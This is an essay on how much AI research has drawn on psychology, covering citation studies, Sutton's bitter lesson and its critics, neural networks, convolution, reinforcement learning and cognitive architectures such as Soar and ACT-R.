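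The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as a link with psychology. Langley's list of early work on human knowledge includes frames, which Marvin Minsky proposed in 1975. A frame is a data structure that stores what people expect in a familiar situation, such as cake and presents at a child's birthday party. Langley can treat frames as part of the alliance because Minsky was thinking about human minds. But Minsky ran no experiments to develop them, and Ringle's complaint was that AI researchers theorised about the mind without using experiments. Both histories sound plausible because much of early AI studied psychological subjects without using psychology's methods.

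Ringle and Langley each relied on examples they had chosen, without counting anything, and each was arguing for a cause. The editors of the column that carried Ringle's article warned readers that he took the value of modelling human thought for granted, and invited replies from people who preferred other methods. Langley founded the journal *Advances in Cognitive Systems* in 2012, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Pat Langley*, and his slides recommend it to readers who want to revive the older approach.

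The best example of cooperation in Ringle's article is script theory, which began without experiments. In the 1970s Roger Schank, an AI researcher, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, proposed that people understand stories using scripts, which are stored sequences of events such as a visit to a restaurant. Programs with scripts could fill in what a story left out. The original theory had a separate, fixed script for each kind of event. Gordon Bower and two other psychologists tested this in 1979 by giving people similar stories about visits to a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor. When people later recalled the stories, they regularly moved events from one to another. The theory could not explain this, because separate scripts should have prevented such mix-ups.

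Schank replaced the fixed scripts with smaller units of memory that several kinds of event could share. A program could combine these units as it read, so it could handle stories that did not follow any one script. An experiment on people had therefore changed the design of an AI system, which is what Ringle wanted. Ringle was writing only a year after Schank published the new theory, too soon to know whether it would improve the programs.

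### Why engineers stayed away

Some AI researchers thought they had good reasons to leave psychology alone. Ringle lists four objections an engineer might raise, and calls all of them strong.

An engineer can often invent a trick for a particular problem faster than a psychologist can get reliable results from people. Ringle accepted this but thought such tricks saved time only in the short run, because each new problem would need a new one. Early programs that let people question a database in English had this fault. People manage a great variety of tasks with flexible methods such as analogy, so he called studying those methods an investment. But engineers can find general methods without studying people. By 1983 other researchers had written database programs that were easy to move from one database to another, and Ringle doesn't say that they learned how from psychologists.

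Experiments also seldom isolate the one ability that a programmer wants. Early speech researchers tried to match single words to stored patterns of sound, but human listeners were little help because they use grammar, meaning and context along with sound. Ringle replied that this mixture was the useful finding. It prompted researchers in the 1970s to build systems such as HEARSAY, which combined several kinds of knowledge and recognised connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The example is now a weaker argument for psychology, because speech researchers turned increasingly to statistical methods in the 1980s. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, credit that change to people with a background in electrical engineering.

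A more basic objection is that brains and computers are different machines, so facts about one may be irrelevant to the other. Ringle replied that nobody had shown that intelligence depends on the brain's particular hardware, so a computer might achieve the same things in its own way. If somebody did show it, AI researchers would have even more reason to study people, since they would need to redesign their computers. He pointed to the interest in parallel computers that followed from evidence that the brain does many things at once.

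These answers make his position very hard to refute, because he would recommend human studies whether or not the hardware matters. They also leave out what else the researchers might have done with their time.

The final objection was that machines were already better than people at tasks such as proving theorems, and studying people would not improve them. Ringle never answers this directly, but later in the article he concedes that psychology has little to offer some parts of AI, including some kinds of automatic deduction and the design of programming languages, and that nobody can define the boundaries of these parts clearly. The concession matters more now than it did in 1983, because machines have since overtaken people at many more tasks.

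Ringle also raised a difficulty that he took from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn and called the grain problem. Suppose a psychologist times people as they add 47 and 38 in their heads and wants to compare them with a program. She has to decide what counts as one step. A step might be each number they would write down on paper, or each time they look up a sum such as 7 + 8 in memory. The program may match people on one choice and differ completely on the other, and she can't tell from the timings which choice is right without further assumptions. Ringle had no general solution and suggested that psychologists and AI researchers work in the same teams.

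Even an engineer who rejected all of this could have used psychologists' vocabulary, but AI researchers relied too much on everyday words for the mind. They liked to call their programs' activities "understanding" or "reasoning", and the word "concept" had at least five meanings in work on semantic networks alone. Ringle recommended narrower terms. A program that correctly links "she" to the woman in the previous sentence does "anaphora resolution", and its designer can report that without claiming it understands anything.

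### Counting references

Citation counts avoid the problem of hand-picked examples. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides the widest one, using a large database of academic papers to follow AI's references to other fields from 1950 onwards. It reports that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while recent ones cite mostly mathematics and computer science. Geography and art are surprising, but there were few AI papers in the 1950s, so a handful of odd references or wrongly labelled papers could have had a large effect.

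The abstract does not mention psychology, but a web summary of the same work, *evolution of AI*, lists "the diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science" among its main trends. A blog post, *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), describes the relevant chart as showing that references to psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell steadily until 1990. These dates are rough because they come from one reader's description of a curve, and the decline described is less absolute than the post's title suggests.

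If the dates are about right, neither Langley's history nor Ringle's fits them perfectly. The decline began some twenty years before the alliance faded in Langley's account, and it continued through the years in which Ringle saw little change. Both men could still be right about the work they knew best, since Newell, Simon and their students could have kept reading psychology while thousands of new researchers did not.

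In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank explains that he and his colleagues were worried about the growing influence of industry laboratories and about social scientists' failure to keep up with AI. They did not set out to test whether AI neglected psychology.

Wahle and colleagues studied a narrower field in more detail: natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They collected about 77,000 NLP papers and the 3.1 million references in them. A program sorted the cited papers into 23 fields by title and abstract, with 86% accuracy.

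| Field cited | Share of NLP's references |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.8% |
| Linguistics | 7.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.8% |
| Psychology | 2.6% |
| Sociology | 1.0% |

The average NLP paper has about 40 references, of which roughly one is to psychology. That share is low even for a field outside psychology. The average across all 23 fields is about five percentage points higher.

Computer science received about 54% of NLP's references in 1990 and 83% in 2020. To put the narrowing into one number, Wahle and colleagues use an index of diversity:

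diversity = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of references that go to one field, and the sum runs over all fields. If every reference goes to the same field, the index is 0. If half go to one field and half to another, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. In the abstract, the index falls from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. But in the main text, it falls by only 0.18 by 2020 for the references NLP papers make, and from 0.59 to 0.31 for the references they receive from other papers. The direction is still clear, because the index cannot exceed about 0.31 once 83% of references go to a single field.

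Among NLP's references to fields outside computer science, the shares for psychology and mathematics rose steeply between 2000 and 2020, while the share for linguistics fell from 60% to 27%. But references to all these outside fields fell from 46% of NLP's total in 1990 to 17% in 2020. For psychology to keep the same share of the total, its share of the outside references would have had to grow 2.7 times over those thirty years.

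Wahle and colleagues think the rise probably comes from programs that deal with behaviour, emotion and well-being. A researcher who wants software to detect signs of depression in online posts will cite psychologists, but she is using psychology to choose and define a task, whereas Ringle and Langley wanted it to influence how the machine thinks.

In a 2022 survey, most of the NLP researchers who responded thought their field should make more use of insights from other fields, but they may not be rewarded for doing so. Before 2000, the most cited NLP papers tended to draw on more fields than other NLP papers did, but in the 2010s they drew on fewer. The field may have stopped rewarding breadth, or the methods that worked best in those years may have needed little from other fields.

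A reader of the 2024 blog post defended AI research more bluntly, saying that papers about aeroplanes probably cited ornithology less after the Wright brothers. That seems right, but so does the blogger's reply that AI researchers who compare their machines with people still need to know what people can do.

### Psychology moved too

Until now the counts have been of AI researchers' references. Links between two fields can also weaken because the other side moves away.

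AI researchers Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 with Allan Collins, a psychologist who also worked in AI. In *Psychology in Cognitive Science*, Gentner (2010) counted the authors in the journal's first two issues of each decade. Psychologists made up about a quarter of them in 1978 and over half in 2008. Two issues are a small sample, but the journal's own records fit her count. In 2005, authors labelled 51% of their submissions as psychology and 13% as artificial intelligence.

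Gentner, a psychologist, was unhappy about this. Part of the cause was harmless: psychologists had broadened their interests and now wrote papers that suited the journal. But she also saw "a degree of imperialism" in colleagues who would not publish a theory unless someone had tested its predictions on human subjects. An AI researcher with a new idea about how any mind might store knowledge could not easily meet that demand. Psychologists had little time to think about such questions, she wrote, because their careers depended on running experiments steadily.

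AI researchers still used the journal *Cognitive Science*. In *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, Goldstone and Leydesdorff (2006) found that computer science and AI journals cited *Cognitive Science* 429 times in 2004, more than psychology journals did. *Cognitive Science* cited those computer science and AI journals only 75 times. On this evidence, cognitive scientists, not AI researchers, paid little attention to the other field.

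The trend over time is less clear. AI journals cited *Cognitive Science* 111 times in 1988 and nearly four times as often in 2004, and their share of all citations to the journal rose from 25% to 39%. But in the 1988 analysis, journals about human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, formed a separate group with 94 citations. No such group emerged in 2004. If most of those journals belong with computer science, the combined share fell from 46% to 39%. AI journals were also publishing far more papers by 2004, which could explain some of the rise in citations. Still, these figures rule out the strongest form of the complaint, that AI researchers had stopped reading cognitive science.

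In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), blame both AI and cognitive science. They think AI narrowed to computer science, and cognitive science to human psychology. They quote the Cognitive Science Society's website, which in 2014 gave its common goal as understanding "the human mind", although the founders had been interested in minds of every kind.

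This makes psychologists' results less useful to an engineer. A psychologist may show that people do a task in a certain way, but Wang and colleagues need to know whether every intelligent system should do it that way, and why. The seven-item limit on immediate memory, for instance, could be a sensible way to concentrate on what matters, or an accident of how neurons work. An engineer should copy it only in the first case. If psychologists don't try to distinguish the two, AI researchers who stop reading their journals lose less than one might infer from the citation counts.

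Psychologists have recently become much more interested in AI, but mostly as something to study. *The Psychological Science of Artificial Intelligence* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes exponential growth over the past decade in research on the mental and behavioural processes that involve AI. This research is distinct from AI researchers' use of psychology in their designs. Wahle and colleagues' figures end in 2022, so they miss nearly all the research that followed the release of ChatGPT in November of that year.

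### Borrowing without citing

A researcher can use an idea from psychology without knowing where it came from. In the early 1960s Edward Feigenbaum described EPAM, a computer model of how people memorise. It sorted what it learned through a branching series of tests. According to *Human and Machine Learning*, a journal article from the early years of machine learning, EPAM influenced the design of a system called CLS, which led to ID3, described by Ross Quinlan in 1986. ID3 learns from examples by building a decision tree, a chain of questions such as "is the patient over 60?" that ends in an answer. It became one of the best-known methods in machine learning. Someone who uses it will cite Quinlan, if anyone, and that citation will count towards computer science.

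Papers outside AI also leave influences out of their references. *An Investigation of AI and Expert Systems Literature* (Menzies, 1989) reports a study in which MacRoberts and MacRoberts tried to identify everything that had influenced 15 genetics papers. They estimated that covering those influences would take 719 references. The papers contained 216, or 30%.

If AI papers are similar, the true influence of psychology could be much larger than its 2.6% share of references suggests. But influences from every field go uncited, including those from mathematics. The omissions would distort the trend only if they had become more common for psychology than for other fields. This is plausible, because the psychological ideas in AI are mostly old and have had time to pass into textbooks under other names. No count shows how large the effect is. References can also overstate influence, as when an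 author mentions a famous psychologist in the introduction but does not use the work.

Gaps and errors in the citation databases are also a problem. When Menzies tried to survey AI publications from the early 1980s, he found that only one of the seven AI journals in his library's catalogue was among the core journals of the leading citation index. For 17 of the 44 prominent authors he looked up, the entries were wrong, missing or confusing. Modern databases are far larger, but the records are thin for AI's early decades, the period on which the two histories disagree.

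Growth alone can also increase the share of a field's references that go to its own papers. In 1980, 5% of the references in NLP papers were to other NLP papers, partly because few existed. The figure rose to 40% by 2020 and reached the average for all fields by 2022. But growth does not explain the whole pattern. Other fields grew too, and over four decades the average field's references became slightly more diverse while NLP's became much less diverse.

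### Too early for evolutionary psychology

The charge that AI neglected evolutionary psychology can apply only to later work, because early AI researchers could not have neglected a school that did not yet exist. Cosmides published her card experiments in 1989, and she and Tooby set out their programme in full in 1992. Samuel, Gelernter, Newell and Simon had done their early work thirty years before that, and the AI researchers Ringle criticised in 1983 also came too early.

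AI researchers could have read earlier work on evolution and behaviour. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, had been describing inborn routines since before the Second World War. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen showed that a greylag goose will roll a stray egg back to her nest with her bill, and often finishes the movement even if someone takes the egg away halfway. Tinbergen's *The Study of Instinct* appeared in 1951, five years before Newell and Simon presented their first program. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists added theories of why animals help their relatives and return favours, which Cosmides and Tooby later built on.

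This research would have given an early AI researcher some useful ideas, such as simple routines that a particular sight or sound sets off. It offered much less to someone who wanted a machine to prove theorems or answer questions in English. The theories about favours and relatives explained why certain behaviour would spread, but didn't describe the mental steps that produce it. A programmer needs those steps, which Cosmides and Tooby later claimed to supply.

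Some researchers close to AI did use biology. A history column in Communications of the ACM describes cybernetics, which looked for mechanisms common to living and artificial systems, and the artificial life movement that revived its spirit. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time and storage. He claimed that they evolved in the same patterns as living populations, but much faster. Around the same time Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that evolution had taken far longer to produce perception and movement than reasoning. He concluded that perception and movement were the harder problems and built insect-like robots to work on them first.

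Ray used evolution as a process that can run inside a computer, and Brooks used the timeline of evolution to decide what to build first. Neither was doing evolutionary psychology in Cosmides and Tooby's sense, because neither asked which problems had shaped the human mind or what mental programs had evolved to solve them.

AI researchers have been able to ask those questions since about 1992, so any real neglect of evolutionary psychology dates from then. If the description of Frank's chart is right, their references to psychology had by then been falling for 25 years. They were unlikely to make an exception for a new and disputed school. Ten years later, Yudkowsky noticed that evolutionary psychology was absent from AI. Nobody seems to have measured this absence, and Wahle and colleagues' count of 23 fields doesn't list evolutionary psychology separately.

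Cognitive scientists did not give evolutionary psychology much space either. Goldstone and Leydesdorff list 73 journals that *Cognitive Science* cited in 2004, and none specialises in evolutionary psychology. The only one with "evolutionary" in its title is about evolutionary computation, in which programmers imitate natural selection to find good solutions. Evolutionary psychologists also publish in general journals, and the list includes *Cognition*, where Cosmides's card experiments appeared, so some of their work may have reached readers that way. Still, an AI researcher who relied on *Cognitive Science* to learn about the mind would probably have come across very little evolutionary psychology.

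## Where AI's successful methods came from

A citation shows that an author knew of an idea, but the idea may not have influenced the author's work. A better way to find out whether knowledge of minds helped AI is to ask where the inventors of its successful methods got them. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist whose first degree was in psychology, gave the best-known answer, which seems to leave psychologists little to contribute.

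### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. The price of computation has fallen exponentially. If it halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. But researchers mostly plan as though their computing power will stay the same, which makes adding human knowledge the obvious way to improve a program.

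According to Sutton, AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which improves the programs at once and satisfies the researchers. Each time, progress later levels off, and the added knowledge may even get in the way. Someone then makes a breakthrough with search or learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can make use of any amount of computation.

His first case is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game were dismayed, and objected that people don't play like that. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on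 knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did far more computation won out. In vision, programmers used to write programs to look for edges or cylinders, but neural networks now learn for themselves what to look for.

Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down. He wants researchers to stop seeking simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build only the methods that let a machine discover such things. His list closely matches core knowledge, so he was rejecting much of what Lake and colleagues had recommended three years earlier.

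However, much of the knowledge that failed in Sutton's cases did not come from psychologists. He describes the mistake as building in "how we think we think", which is the introspection that Ringle had complained about. Speech recognition is a harder case for the critics, because phoneticians' knowledge of speech sounds and the vocal tract comes from measurement, and statistical methods still outperformed systems built on it.

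### What Deep Blue knew

Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, replied that Deep Blue was a poor example of computation beating knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged each one by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook stuck behind its own pawn about half the credit for an open file if the pawn had a chance to capture an enemy pawn and so might leave the file. Deep Blue's designers thought this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

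Nielsen accepts that programs that start with only the rules have since overtaken Deep Blue's approach, but he objects that Sutton says what wins "ultimately" without saying when. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program built in 1997 that learned entirely by itself. He also thinks Sutton chose his cases from the problems where human understanding does worst. It does better in arithmetic, where nobody trains a neural network to do a pocket calculator's job, and in factoring large numbers, where mathematicians' insights have brought far greater speedups than faster chips have.

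Nielsen's objection shows that built-in knowledge can be valuable for decades, but nearly all his examples are knowledge about a task. Knowing when a blocked rook still has some value, for example, doesn't help an engineer understand a chess player's mind. A reader can therefore agree with Nielsen over Sutton and still doubt Langley and Tooby.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed Sutton's vision example in *A Better Lesson*. Sutton briefly concedes that modern vision networks have convolution and some related assumptions built in, and Brooks argues that this concession defeats the example. People designed convolution to handle the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks estimates that a network that had to learn this fact would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

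Brooks also thought that vision networks needed more built-in structure. One network, trained for self-driving cars, had misread stop signs with tape on them as 45 mph speed limit signs. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. Engineers could fix the network with a vast set of labelled pictures, but Brooks considered this "sleight of hand", because people would still supply the knowledge through the labels. He is right that this still takes human work, but labelling pictures requires no theory of how people see colour, so an engineer may prefer it.

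### Artificial neurons

Convolution is a way of arranging artificial neurons, which are AI's oldest borrowing from the study of brains. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs, it computes "and" if the threshold is 2, since both inputs must be on for it to fire, and "or" if the threshold is 1.

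Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, made such units learn. He described his perceptron in *Psychological Review* in 1958. It multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, and adds the results. If the perceptron should have fired and did not, the learning rule raises the weights of the inputs that were on. If it fired by mistake, the rule lowers them. Rosenblatt and other early builders of neural networks mostly used them to sort patterns into classes.

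One layer of such units can learn only fairly simple distinctions, and most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks around 1970. Psychologists were prominent in the revival of 1986. David Rumelhart was a mathematical psychologist, and Geoffrey Hinton had a first degree in experimental psychology. With Ronald Williams, they popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. In the same year, Rumelhart and another psychologist, James McClelland, published two volumes of network models of perception, memory and language. One network learned the past tense of English verbs and, like a small child, went through a stage of producing forms such as "goed".

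These researchers wanted to explain the human mind, and their work contributed a great deal to modern AI. But backpropagation was not a discovery about people or brains. Paul Werbos had described the method in 1974, and it is hard to see how real neurons could send the necessary corrections backwards through their connections. Psychology contributed researchers who were interested in neural networks when most AI researchers were not.

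### A useful mistake about cats

Convolutional networks seem to be a much clearer case of borrowing. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to light in one small region of the cat's view. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based his neocognitron, a layered network for recognising patterns, on their work. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and networks descended from it later came to dominate computer vision.

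In such a network, a small grid of weights called a filter moves across the picture and detects the same pattern wherever it appears. In a picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high, a 5 by 5 filter fits in 96 × 96, or 9,216, positions. The network learns only 25 weights for this pattern because all the positions share them. If each position had its own weights, the network would have to learn 230,400.

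Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went back to Hubel and Wiesel's papers and found that their data contradict weight sharing. Weight sharing made brain-inspired convolution practical by treating all the cells in a layer as shifted copies of one another. The real cells differed in shape, and the regions they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, whereas the sharp centre of human vision covers only about one degree. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also showed that these regions grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

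Gershman concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly moved from engineering to neuroscience. He thinks nobody can discover a principle just by looking at neurons, because an observer needs a computational theory to tell which details matter.

Hassabis and colleagues (2017) had defended the opposite view in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They called neuroscience a rich source of new algorithms and architectures, and pointed out that the human brain is the only existing proof that human-like intelligence is possible. Hassabis also co-founded the AI company DeepMind, so his opinion has some practical success behind it.

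The history of convolution partly supports each side. Fukushima took the general plan, with small local detectors feeding into later layers, from physiologists, but the copying of weights is an engineer's simplification that suits pictures. Brooks is therefore correct that convolution is built-in knowledge, but the most valuable part of that knowledge is about pictures.

### Rewards

Psychology's strongest claim to have shaped AI's successful methods is reinforcement learning. In the mid-1970s Sutton, then a Stanford undergraduate, read everything he could find in the library about machine learning. He recalls in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* that he was disappointed because it was mostly about learning from examples, and he knew from psychology that animals "do things to get rewards".

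The psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated the principle in 1911 as the law of effect. An animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if it leads to satisfaction, and less likely if it leads to discomfort. In the 1970s, A. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, had proposed that individual neurons seek rewards in this way. Sutton wrote to him, and after graduating joined Andrew Barto on a project at the University of Massachusetts to test Klopf's idea.

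Barto and Sutton's first finding is among the best evidence in AI's history for the charge of neglect. Barto (2019) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* that when they read the early literature on machine learning, they were surprised that AI researchers had mostly neglected learning by trial and error. A few pioneers had tried it in the 1950s, but most had moved on to error correction without noticing the difference. The perceptron learned by error correction, in which the learner is shown the right answer, as when a teacher corrects a pupil's spelling. Animals often have to learn by trial and error. A comedian, for example, hears only how loudly the audience laughs, and has to try other jokes to find out whether they would have gone better.

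### Two learning rules

Psychologists had also put animal learning into equations. In one kind of experiment, a rabbit hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, and after some repetitions it closes its inner eyelid at the tone alone. If the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rabbit learns little or nothing about the light, even though the puff follows it every time. Psychologists call this blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it by proposing that animals learn only when they are surprised:

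ΔV = αβ(R − V_total)

V is how strongly one signal, such as the tone, predicts the puff, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. R is the highest prediction strength the puff can support. V_total is the sum of V over all the signals present, and α and β set the speed of learning.

If αβ is 0.2 and R is 1, the tone gains 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 on the first trial, because the rabbit expects nothing. On the second it gains 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, for a total of 0.36, and after twenty trials the total is about 0.99. When the light is added, the remaining surprise is only about 0.01, so the tone blocks the light, which gains only about 0.002.

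Sutton and Barto note in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* that two electrical engineers, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, were the first to describe this rule, as a way of training networks. They published it in 1960, twelve years before the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot account for signals that predict other signals. Pavlov trained a dog to expect food at the sound of a metronome. His assistant then showed the dog a black square before starting the metronome, and gave no food. Within ten repetitions the dog salivated at the square. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the metronome (V = 1) predicts food but none comes, so the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The square's value is then −0.2 after the first trial, which makes it a signal that no food will come.

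Sutton's temporal-difference rule, which he published in full in 1988, compares predictions made at successive moments:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Here V is the reward the learner expects from a given moment on, r is any reward that arrives between one moment and the next, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α is the speed of learning. The error δ is positive when the learner's prospects have just improved. In this example, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.2. When the metronome follows the square, no food has arrived yet, so r is 0 and δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The square's value rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Like Pavlov's dog, the learner has begun to expect food after the square, although food has never followed it. At the next moment no food comes, and the metronome's value falls from 1 to 0.8. If nobody ever feeds the dog again, both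 expectations will fade.

A chess program can use the same rule to learn which of its moves were good. If its estimated chance of winning rises from 40% to 55% after a move, it can count the increase as a reward without waiting for the game to end.

Gershman doubts that experiments on animals led Sutton and Barto to the temporal-difference rule. They wrote about conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same experiments, but the rule appears only in the later work. Their understanding of the engineering problem had changed in between.

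The rule also had precursors outside psychology. Samuel's checkers program, one of Ringle's examples of neglect, already adjusted its score for a position to agree with its scores for later positions. In the same decade, the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a closely related method that finds the best series of decisions by working backwards from the end. Neither man was studying animals, and as far as Barto could discover, they reached the central idea without knowing of each other's work.

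As Gershman argues, the data did not contain the solution, but researchers also need to know which problems are worth solving. Sutton took his problem from psychology when most of AI had dropped it. The ACM, the computing society that gave Sutton and Barto the 2024 Turing Award, names cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience as inspirations for reinforcement learning. It is right in the limited sense that psychology supplied the problem.

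The method later helped psychology and neuroscience in turn. It predicted that a newly added signal would escape blocking if it started before the old one. Nobody had yet observed this, but psychologists confirmed it in rabbits in 1987. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that dopamine-releasing cells behave much like δ. They respond to unexpected rewards and, after training, to the first sign that a reward is coming.

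It is harder to say whether neglecting trial and error delayed AI much. The method's first spectacular success was TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro described in 1992. It combined the temporal-difference rule with a network trained by backpropagation, and it needed more than a million games against itself to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans. A laboratory that found the rule in 1965 could have had the theory twenty years sooner, but it probably wouldn't have had a computer fast enough to produce impressive results.

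### A borrowed word

Other supposed borrowings are much weaker. Large language models use a design called the transformer, which depends on an operation with a psychological name, "attention". Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced a version of it in 2014 to improve translation programs, which compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it and did badly on long sentences. Attention let the program use every word of the original sentence at each step of the translation.

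The program scores each word for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, the usual formula gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then averages the information stored for the three words using these weights.

Human attention also favours some things over others, but psychologists study it largely because it is limited. A party guest who follows one conversation misses most of what the people behind her say. A transformer computes weights for all the words available to it at the same time, and it runs many such operations in parallel. Its design has no equivalent of the guest's limit. The engineers were solving a problem with long sentences, and calling their solution "attention" makes it sound more psychological than it is.

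### The half of psychology that AI used

Apart from convolution, nearly all the ideas AI has successfully borrowed are general learning mechanisms. The perceptron's learning rule works the same way whether the inputs describe faces or tumours, and the temporal-difference rule works the same way whether the reward is food or a won game.

Cosmides and Tooby were not alone in thinking that mechanisms of this kind could never be enough. Cognitive psychology developed in the 1950s and 1960s partly as a revolt against behaviourists, who had hoped to explain most behaviour by conditioning. As psychologists turned to reasoning and memory, experiments on how rats and pigeons learn became less central to the subject. Sutton and Barto found their problem in this research on animal learning while it was losing favour.

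AI researchers did use psychology, and some of it served them very well, but they took little from the work that critics such as Langley and Tooby most wanted them to read. The critics may have overrated that work, or it may have been harder to program. A general learning rule fits on one line, while a theory of how people understand stories is long, disputed and full of gaps, so engineers will tend to borrow the rule even if the theory matters more to intelligence.

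### Programs that model the whole mind

Some AI researchers did try to build on the rest of psychology. In 1982 John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar, a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, including its memory systems and how it makes decisions and learns. The programmer adds knowledge about particular tasks.

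Soar has a working memory for the current situation and a long-term memory that includes rules of the form "if this is so, consider doing that". Suppose it controls a robot that has to deliver a parcel to the third floor. One rule proposes the stairs and another the lift. If a third rule prefers the lift for heavy parcels, and this parcel is heavy, Soar chooses the lift. If no rule settles the choice, Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse and sets itself the new goal of deciding between the two. It may simulate each route and find that the stairs take longer. It then stores the result as a new rule, so that next time it can choose at once. Its designers call this chunking, after the grouping that Miller had described in human memory. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) calls writing new rules Soar's most remarkable form of learning, since it amounts to a program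 updating its own source code.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed over several decades, also chooses among rules, but it adds numbers that determine how quickly a memory comes to mind. The main one is activation:

B = ln(Σ t^−0.5)

Each t is the time since one use of the memory. If someone used a phone number 4 hours ago and 100 hours ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and B is about −0.5. If they also used it 1 hour ago, the sum is 1.6 and B rises to about 0.5. Higher activation means quicker and more reliable recall, so ACT-R can predict how long people will take and where they will make mistakes.

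*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) finds the two architectures similar in structure but different in purpose. Researchers mainly use ACT-R to model human behaviour, while Soar's designers want to build general AI agents. Langley, who belongs to the same tradition, developed the ICARUS architecture. His cognitive systems movement calls on AI researchers to study complete minds again, with human thought as a guide.

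Soar has controlled robots and flown simulated aircraft in military exercises, and ACT-R formed the basis of software that teaches school mathematics. *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026) considers both as tools for modelling the skills of human welders. But after forty years, no cognitive architecture can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a large language model.

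The most likely reason is that an architecture specifies how a mind uses knowledge, but people must supply most of that knowledge. Chunking, in its basic form, makes Soar faster at what it could already work out without adding new facts. Soar's designers later added other kinds of learning, including reinforcement learning, but none that could absorb a library's worth of knowledge. The rules also need symbols such as "door" and "parcel" to work on, and until neural networks improved, programs could rarely extract these reliably from camera images.

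Researchers in the field have in effect accepted part of this diagnosis by turning to language models for the missing knowledge. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to write rules for Soar from ordinary language. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* in turn borrows Soar's division into memories and a decision loop to organise programs built around a language model. So cognitive architecture researchers may have been right about how to arrange a mind but mistaken in thinking that this was the main difficulty.

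Soar and ACT-R do not test Cosmides and Tooby's claims, because both divide the mind into general functions such as memory and action, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to theirs. The two programs show only that one way of following psychologists' advice did not lead to general intelligence.

### Money, chips and customers

The successful methods also had advantages unrelated to how closely they resembled the mind, and the most important was computing power. Manufacturers developed fast graphics chips for video games, and these happened to be very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. They are much less help in checking thousands of "if–then" rules against a changing working memory. Sutton could reply that this supports his argument that researchers should choose methods that will benefit from future hardware. That is sound advice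 for an engineer, but it means we can't tell from the record which approach would have won if computers had improved more slowly.

Commercial demand also favoured neural networks. Companies would pay for a program that could only label photographs or translate web pages, and a neural network could do either job. A model of the whole mind had few obvious buyers until it was good at many tasks. Once neural networks began to earn money, their owners could afford larger ones. Brooks complained in 2019 that only very large companies could pay to train many of the latest networks, and he doubted that this could last. The companies went on paying, and no cognitive architecture has received comparable investment.

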